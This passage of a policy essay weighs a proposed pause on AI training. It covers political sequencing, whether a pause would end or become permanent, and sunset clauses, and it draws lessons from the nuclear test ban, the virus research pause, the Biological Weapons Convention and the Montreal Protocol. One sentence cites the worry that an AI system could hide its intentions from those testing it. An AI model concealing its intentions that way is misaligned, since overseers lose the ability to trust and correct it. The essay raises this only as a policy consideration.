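Leicht expects that if the coalition did succeed, people worried about catastrophe would have the least influence in it. Negotiators would keep whatever was popular and drop details such as the export ban or limits on AI that companies use internally. They would also want a domestic victory before the next presidential primaries, long before anyone could negotiate a treaty. He considers an enforceable treaty essential because a single country that refused to join could attract the computers, money and researchers that left America. He therefore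 thinks the version likely to pass is also the most harmful one.

The evidence for his prediction about bargaining is strong. The data centre moratorium deals far more with jobs and electricity than with dangerous AI, and state legislators repeatedly cut from their bills the powers to stop developers. His claim about the treaty is less well supported. A country without advanced chips or large data centres could not take over frontier training quickly, and in Gan's simulation a leader that paused alone to do safety research lowered the danger at least a little.

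Leicht prefers to start with transparency and whistleblower protection, then build a market for independent audits, and finally add targeted rules where the audits reveal problems. This is policy sequencing, and Illinois took the second step within a year of California taking the first. But the plan could also crowd out stronger laws, because voters who hear about transparency laws and audits may decide nothing more is necessary. His last step would bring in the difficult powers, which American state legislators have so far refused to keep. The plan also assumes there will be enough time to learn from the audits before the danger becomes acute.

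### Do strong demands make moderate ones easier to pass?

Advocates of a pause can reply that even a bill that fails may help. Legislators consider only a limited range of policies respectable, known as the Overton window. Demanding a pause could widen that range, making compulsory audits or a standby power to suspend development look moderate by comparison. A related idea, the radical flank effect, is that an extreme group can increase support for moderates in the same movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in the 1980s that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations had grown as more radical groups became prominent.

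Experiments give this argument limited support. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants in total. A radical group's use of radical tactics, such as destroying property, increased support for a moderate group, but its radical aims did not. A bill in Congress is radical only in its aims, so it may not have the same effect. But violent tactics could do great harm, including by causing the backlash that Bostrom feared.

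The carbon tax experiments are slightly more encouraging for pause advocates. People who considered the tax first were neither more nor less willing to accept the nudge. An advocate who wants both a strong measure and a mild one would do well to ask for the strong one first and to say clearly what the mild one leaves undone.

Leicht argues that a radical flank cannot help here because the pause has no friendly moderates. Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the data centre moratorium within hours, and Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI proposal had almost nothing in common with it. Leicht adds that a watered-down pause may backfire, unlike a watered-down climate policy, which still cuts some emissions. Moderates would also be more likely to borrow the popular language about jobs than the warnings about catastrophe.

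Some moderate proposals have appeared since he wrote. The FRONTIER Act contains a power to suspend development, and the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar before asking for something more measured. But the pause campaign probably deserves little credit for the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte wanted preemption and had to offer something in exchange, and by the end of the summer the attack on Hugging Face had given legislators a more direct reason to act. The best evidence for a radical flank effect would be a senator or a company accepting a particular rule to avoid a pause, and nobody has documented such a case.

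### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett cited earlier on compute and verification) raised the opposite worry in the 2023 debate that Ben West hosted. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through legal restrictions with no predictable end. Governments could do this openly, by extending a temporary pause, or by making safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them.

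He expected a temporary pause to continue by default, because he knew of no way to prove that an AI system was not hiding its intentions. A compute overhang would make governments more reluctant to end the pause the longer it lasted, because they would fear a larger jump when it ended. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm, but thought an indefinite one would probably do harm. It would delay medical and economic progress, and as AI became cheaper to train, maintaining the pause might require a global police state.

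Barnett's historical examples are mixed. He notes that scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, while restrictions on human cloning have lasted. His example of an extended pause is Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power for three months in 2011 and later abandoned it altogether. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so its moratorium revived an earlier decision with strong public support.

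Bans last more easily when few people would profit from ending them. Very few companies were waiting to sell human cloning, whereas AI developers have signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing and would keep lobbying for permission to resume. Belrose, who shares Barnett's concern about overhang, expected that pressure to grow during a pause. A pause under the current president and with this industry seems much more likely to end too soon than to never end, though a serious AI disaster could reverse that judgement.

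The condition for ending a pause also matters. Barnett's worry applies most strongly to a pause that lasts until someone proves AI safe, because that proof may be impossible. It applies less to the Sanders and Casar bill, whose pause ends once a department has staff and rules, though the department could still refuse every charter.

### Expiry dates and hindsight

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, addresses Barnett's worry. It can also win votes from legislators who would reject a permanent law. It mainly changes who benefits from inaction. Forty-one senators can usually block a bill, so they can keep a permanent pause in place by blocking its repeal, or end one with a sunset clause by blocking its renewal.

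An expiry date therefore favours whichever side is better organised when it arrives. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. The industry wanted the moratorium to continue, and Congress extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2016. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years. Gun owners' organisations opposed the ban, and Congress let it expire in 2004. An AI pause would resemble the weapons ban, because the industry would oppose it.

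The weapons ban also shows how exemptions can weaken the case for renewal. It let people keep and sell weapons and magazines made before it took effect. Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, concluded in 2004 that these older magazines had delayed its effects and that any effect on gun violence might be too small to measure reliably. Opponents could then argue that the ban had failed. Similarly, a training pause that let developers keep improving existing models might produce no visible slowdown, and Congress might conclude that pauses do not work when it had tested only one with a large gap.

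An effective pause could look pointless too, because voters would see its drawbacks but not the catastrophe it prevented. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though they estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who supported an AI pause could likewise expect little credit for preventing a disaster.

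An expiry date in a weak law can help supporters of stronger rules. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets. The same law stopped states and the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements, but only until the middle of 1969. As that date approached, federal regulators proposed much tougher rules on advertising, and in 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio. The deadline had forced Congress to reconsider stronger rules that the law had blocked for four years. For an AI law, this is a reason to put an expiry date on any preemption of other rules but not on the safety duties.

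A review date requires officials to report on a law without ending it. A review works better for a pause if the report comes several months before a decision and covers what the pause was supposed to achieve. Regulators could test the strongest existing models on the first day and again before the review, publish what safety researchers learned in between, and list the training that continued under exemptions or abroad. Developers would have to provide most of this information, so the law would need to require them to collect it from the start.

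## What happened when other moratoria were partial?

Governments have restricted dangerous technologies before, nearly always with gaps. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended most nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons without providing for inspections. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required only a 50 percent cut in the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 2014 to 2017, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The Montreal Protocol grew into an almost complete ban, while the others stayed partial or weak. None of the four clearly made the world more dangerous than it would have been otherwise, though the Biological Weapons Convention comes closest.

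Only the funding measure was strictly a pause, because the three treaties had no planned end. But nuclear testing also stopped for almost three years before the 1963 treaty, and how that pause ended is directly relevant to the compute overhang argument.

### The nuclear testing pause of 1958

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its nuclear tests. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and the three countries agreed to start talks on 31 October on a permanent ban. All three held last-minute tests in September and October (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). France was not part of the arrangement and exploded its first bomb in 1960.

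The pause had no inspectors and no agreed length. It held until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The table uses yearly counts from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997). Its atmospheric figures include a few underwater tests.

| Period | Atmospheric tests by the US, USSR and Britain | Underground tests by the same three | Their total per year | Atmospheric tests by France and China |
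|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1958 | 269 | 22 | 36 | 0 |
| 1959–1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961–1962 | 175 | 71 | 123 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964–1971 | 0 | 474 | 59 | 38 |

The three countries carried out 246 tests in the 16 months after the pause ended, compared with 171 in all of 1957 and 1958. A 50-megaton Soviet test in 1961 was the largest explosion anyone has set off. The test pause is a closer parallel to an AI overhang than the land speed record is, because weapons laboratories kept designing bombs while they could not test them and had a backlog when the pause ended.

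Still, the pause did not clearly increase the total number of tests. The three countries averaged about 62 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, slightly more than in 1957 and about half as many as in 1958, when the last-minute rush inflated the count. Testing had also been growing quickly before the pause, and the Berlin crisis would have encouraged more of it anyway. The pause seems mainly to have postponed tests and bunched them together.

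### Why underground tests stayed legal

The negotiators in Geneva wanted to ban all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Countries could detect explosions in the air, the sea and space from a distance, but a small underground explosion produces much the same seismic signal as an earthquake. Scientists from both sides concluded in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

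A scientific mistake made agreement harder. After American underground tests later that year, US Air Force analysts concluded that far more earthquakes would look like explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. The analysts had overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators rightly disputed the figures, but the work was so secret that American reviewers took several years to find the error. By then the error had strengthened the case for more inspections than the Soviet government would accept.

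The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in its history *Comprehensive Test Ban*, says the 1963 talks could not produce a complete ban because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over inspections. They did move closer on the number. The American negotiators first asked for 20 inspections a year and later treated 8 to 10 as enough, and the president would consider 5 or 6. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered 2 or 3 at the end of 1962. But the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies. He later wrote that the inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

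Some American officials would have accepted imperfect monitoring. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, thought a reasonable chance of detection would deter cheating, but conservative senators insisted on a system that would catch every violation. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, 34 senators proposed in May 1963 to settle for a partial ban. Khrushchev, who had long refused one, accepted it that summer, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August.

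The exemption for underground tests also had supporters in the military. President Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would probably have defeated it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists their conditions for supporting it, which were "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground testing, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice, and better monitoring. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes these safeguards as key to winning the Senate's approval.

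The bargain therefore left a gap and committed the government to making full use of it. A pause on AI training could have the same effect if its sponsors won over defence-minded legislators by promising more money for military AI. A later Congress would then find it harder to close the military exemption, because military AI would have its own budget and laboratories.

### Less fallout, but the same arms race

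The treaty largely achieved its public health aim. In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, UNSCEAR, the United Nations' radiation committee, estimates that the average person's yearly dose from atmospheric tests fell about 95 percent, from a peak of 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 to below 0.006 by the 1990s. The peak was only about 5 percent of the dose people receive from natural sources, but people downwind of the test sites received much more than the average.

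Radioactive decay would have reduced the dose after any halt, so the treaty helped by preventing another test series like that of 1961 and 1962. The dose kept falling even though France and China, which refused to sign, exploded 69 more bombs in the atmosphere by 1980. Underground tests sometimes leaked too, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that radioactive gas and particles from American and Soviet tests crossed borders. The treaty forbids underground tests that spread debris beyond the testing country's territory, according to FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, but neither government wanted to challenge the other over the leaks.

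The arms race continued after the 1963 treaty. The three signatories carried out 1,199 underground tests from 1964 onwards, about 67 percent of all their tests. Their yearly rate in the eight years after 1963 was well above that of the 1950s but less than half that of 1961 and 1962, so whether testing rose or fell depends on the baseline. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, agrees that it did little to limit the arms race but thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because testing underground costs much more. The treaty did not deter China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964.

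The treaty may also have removed the pressure for a stronger one. Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023) argues that once people stopped worrying about fallout, they stopped campaigning against testing. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer describes how American public involvement with the issue of nuclear weapons fell to a low level after the Senate vote and stayed there until the late 1970s. The Joint Chiefs had also feared complacency, but about defence. Their most serious reservation was that a "euphoria in the West" would make people unwilling to keep paying for it.

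The treaty was not the only cause of this decline, since the Vietnam War soon took up much of the peace movement's energy. But it plausibly contributed by fixing the part of the problem that voters noticed. Fallout had reached people through the milk their children drank, while an explosion under the Nevada desert affected almost nobody directly. A deal in Congress over data centres' electricity could have the same effect.

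Governments did not agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests until 1996. In 1988, other countries proposed extending the 1963 treaty to underground tests, but the United States opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. The US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Even so, testing has almost stopped. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) counts 2,056 tests since 1945, only ten of them after 1996.

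Even without the partial treaty, a complete ban in 1963 was unlikely, because the two sides had failed to agree on inspections for five years and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing. The more likely alternative was further testing in the atmosphere, probably with another voluntary pause at some point. The treaty reduced harm compared with that. If it also delayed a complete ban, the harm from that delay is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows whether an angrier public could have overcome the dispute about inspections during the 1960s.

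### The pause on virus experiments

Gain-of-function research, as the term is used here, changes a virus in ways that might make it deadlier or more contagious. In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to a voluntary pause, which was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In the summer of 2014 a series of accidents at American government laboratories, including a possible exposure of staff to live anthrax, revived the argument over this research.

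That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals through the air. It asked researchers who were already federally funded to pause such experiments voluntarily. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy, a condition much like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill.

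The pause had large gaps, leaving out every other virus and all research funded by companies, charities or foreign governments. Officials restricted funding because the White House could do so at once, whereas a legal ban would have needed Congress. Agency heads could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause initially stopped 21 projects. By the time it ended, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Scientists had argued, reasonably, that they needed MERS viruses adapted to mice to test vaccines and drugs.

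Whether an experiment fell within the pause often depended on a prediction about its result. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project by an American charity and a laboratory in Wuhan to combine parts of bat coronaviruses. The researchers had to stop if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Officials classified the experiment before anyone could know how dangerous the product would be. Pausing AI models according to their capabilities poses the same difficulty. This comparison does not depend on the origin of COVID-19, which scientists and governments still dispute.

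In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause and a new framework replaced it, under which a committee in the Department of Health and Human Services would review proposals that might produce enhanced versions of any virus or bacterium capable of causing a pandemic. The framework covered more organisms than the pause had, but it allowed work case by case instead of halting it. It depended on funding officials to refer projects, and in its first four years the committee reviewed only three. By early 2019 the government had approved further bird flu work by the two groups whose experiments had started the controversy.

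There is no estimate of how much research moved abroad, because nobody has published a count of comparable experiments in other countries before and during the pause. The pause did affect some foreign work, since the Dutch group relied partly on American grants. Laboratories with other funding could continue, but they could have done the same work without a pause, and three years is a short time to build a high-security laboratory and train its staff.

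Without the pause, the 11 projects that got no exemption would probably have continued, perhaps in modified form. The pause therefore reduced work in a small field only slightly, and the delay to some useful research was also modest. The more lasting benefit was an official study of the risks and a new review process. That process was weak, and the debate continued. The White House issued a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on funding the most dangerous experiments.

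### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It does not provide for inspections and created no organisation to carry them out. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto an investigation of itself.

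Negotiators left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention for technical and political reasons. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a dangerous quantity fits in a small building. The Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections in general. An early British draft would have let the United Nations investigate reports that a country had used biological weapons, but the Americans and Soviets dropped that provision from their joint text. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The United States therefore gave up little by joining, and cheating by other countries did not seem very dangerous.

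The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines but also developed weapons. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

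The treaty arguably made this worse. It led the Soviet leadership to expect that its rivals would have no such weapons, which made having them more valuable. It also gave the leadership a reason to hide the programme inside civilian institutes, where outsiders were less likely to look. Western governments may also have paid less attention to the threat because of the treaty. When people fell ill in Sverdlovsk, officials had one more reason to mislead the doctors because they were concealing a treaty violation.

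The timing weakens most of this argument. The United States gave up its weapons in 1969, more than two years before anyone signed the treaty, so the Soviet opportunity came from that unilateral decision. The Soviet programme was already decades old, and its expansion owed much to scientists who had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce better weapons. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were still working on weapons in secret. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that US intelligence had used double agents to feed them false information to that effect. The Soviet Union would have kept a weapons programme secret with or without a treaty, as it did with most military research.

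The convention therefore mainly failed to stop the programme. It may have changed where the Soviet Union hid the programme, and perhaps how closely others watched, but there is little evidence that it made the programme much larger. It also gave the American and British governments a legal basis to demand explanations after Pasechnik defected. Garthoff's account suggests two risks for an AI pause. A country that doubts its rival has stopped may race in secret, and a state that spreads false hints about its capabilities could start a race it does not want.

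Countries later tried to add inspections, negotiating a protocol from 1995 until July 2001. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. After half a century, the convention still has no inspection system, even though everyone endorses it.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and as solvents. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. These bans covered only one product, and growing use in refrigeration, foam and electronics had pushed world production up again by the mid-1980s.

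British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it in two steps to half that level by the end of the 1990s. It required only a freeze for three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It did not restrict several other substances that destroy ozone, such as carbon tetrachloride. Developing countries could wait ten years to comply, and the Soviet Union could finish factories it had already planned.

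Most of these gaps came from bargaining. American negotiators had proposed an eventual cut of about 95 percent, while the European Community, whose chemical companies exported large amounts of CFCs, wanted a much smaller one. Developing countries did not want to give up cheap refrigeration to address damage that rich countries had done.

The initial terms of the Montreal Protocol were too weak, and scientists calculated that chlorine in the upper atmosphere would keep rising under them for decades. But governments agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996. They also added ozone-depleting substances that the original terms had left out. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

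The Montreal Protocol's text made it easier to strengthen. Expert panels had to review the science at least every four years, starting in 1990. If the members could not reach consensus, they could tighten the cuts on chemicals already listed by a two-thirds vote, as long as that majority accounted for at least half of consumption. The tighter cuts then bound every member, without a new treaty or a vote in each parliament. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a new statute to change its compute threshold.

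The Montreal Protocol's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and importing certain products containing CFCs from them. A country that stayed out could keep making the chemicals but would lose most of its customers. These rules depended only on whether a country was a member, while the export ban in S. 4214 depends on whether an official finds foreign laws "comparable". The trade rules were not enough to bring in China and India, which joined only after the London meeting created a fund to pay developing countries' costs.

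Industry support came partly from self-interest. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed regulation for years and had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980. It accepted the idea of international limits in 1986. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses beyond Antarctica, it announced that it would stop making CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. DuPont had the laboratories to develop replacements, which would sell at higher prices, and a worldwide phase-out would guarantee a market for them. Some of those replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them.

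Some leakage occurred under the Montreal Protocol. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States, where a tax and the approaching phase-out had raised the price. After 2012, emissions of CFC-11 rose unexpectedly, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by sampling the air. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again by 2019. Neither episode came close to cancelling the protocol's benefits.

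In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without controls on ozone-depleting chemicals. They found that if production had grown by 3 percent a year, two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. This comparison is extreme because it assumes 80 years of unrestricted growth, and governments would surely have reacted to such damage at some point. But the weak agreement of 1987 was clearly better than none, even compared with a world that acted ten years later, mainly because of what governments later added to it.

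### How the cases compare

| Measure | Main gap | Why the gap remained | What happened | Probable result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Underground tests; France and China | Dispute over inspections; military demands | Fallout fell by about 95 percent; underground testing became routine | More atmospheric tests; an early complete ban unlikely |
| Funding pause, 2014–2017 | Other viruses, other funders, exempted projects | The White House controlled only federal money; vaccine research needed some experiments | 21 projects stopped, ten later exempted; weak reviews followed | About 11 more projects; a review process later or not at all |
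| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Inspections | Soviet refusal; weapons work resembles medicine | A large secret Soviet programme | Much the same Soviet programme, with less legal basis for confronting it |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Half of CFC use; several chemicals; delays for poorer countries | European producers; cost to developing countries | Near-complete phase-out | Much greater ozone loss, or later controls |

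Two features separate the Montreal Protocol from the rest. Scientists could measure compliance from the air without anyone's permission, and its rules let members act quickly on the findings. The 1963 treaty had the means to detect atmospheric tests but no procedure that made governments revisit the question of underground tests. The weapons convention had no means of detecting violations and no way to act on them.

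The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is less encouraging for AI than it looks. A factory that cheats on CFCs does damage in proportion to its output, but a single AI developer, like a single weapons laboratory, could cause a catastrophe.

Commercial incentives also make an AI pause harder than the earlier moratoria. CFCs were a minor product for DuPont and had substitutes, but advanced models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller specialised systems could replace advanced models for some tasks, but a company that hopes to automate most human work has no obvious substitute to sell. Nuclear tests earned no commercial profit, and the virus experiments involved a few dozen scientists, so neither case shows how an industry with trillions of dollars at stake would behave.

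A large AI training site is easier to detect than a biological laboratory because it draws so much power, but no instrument outside the building can measure AI progress the way a sampling station measures CFCs. AI is also much easier to copy than in any of the four earlier cases. A country that learned of another's nuclear test still had to make its own plutonium, which took years, and even a virus needs a skilled laboratory, but someone who steals a model's weights can run it at once on a modest number of chips. A gap in an AI pause could therefore matter within months, even if a similar gap in an earlier moratorium took other countries a decade to exploit.

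Four cases cannot show how often partial measures fail, and these four are all well known. Montreal is known because it succeeded, the weapons convention because the Soviet violation was so large, and the virus pause because of a bitter public argument. The list omits moratoria that quietly lapsed, were never tested, or never passed because their supporters refused to compromise. The estimates of what would have happened otherwise are also judgements, and they are least secure for the weapons convention because historians still have only part of the Soviet record.
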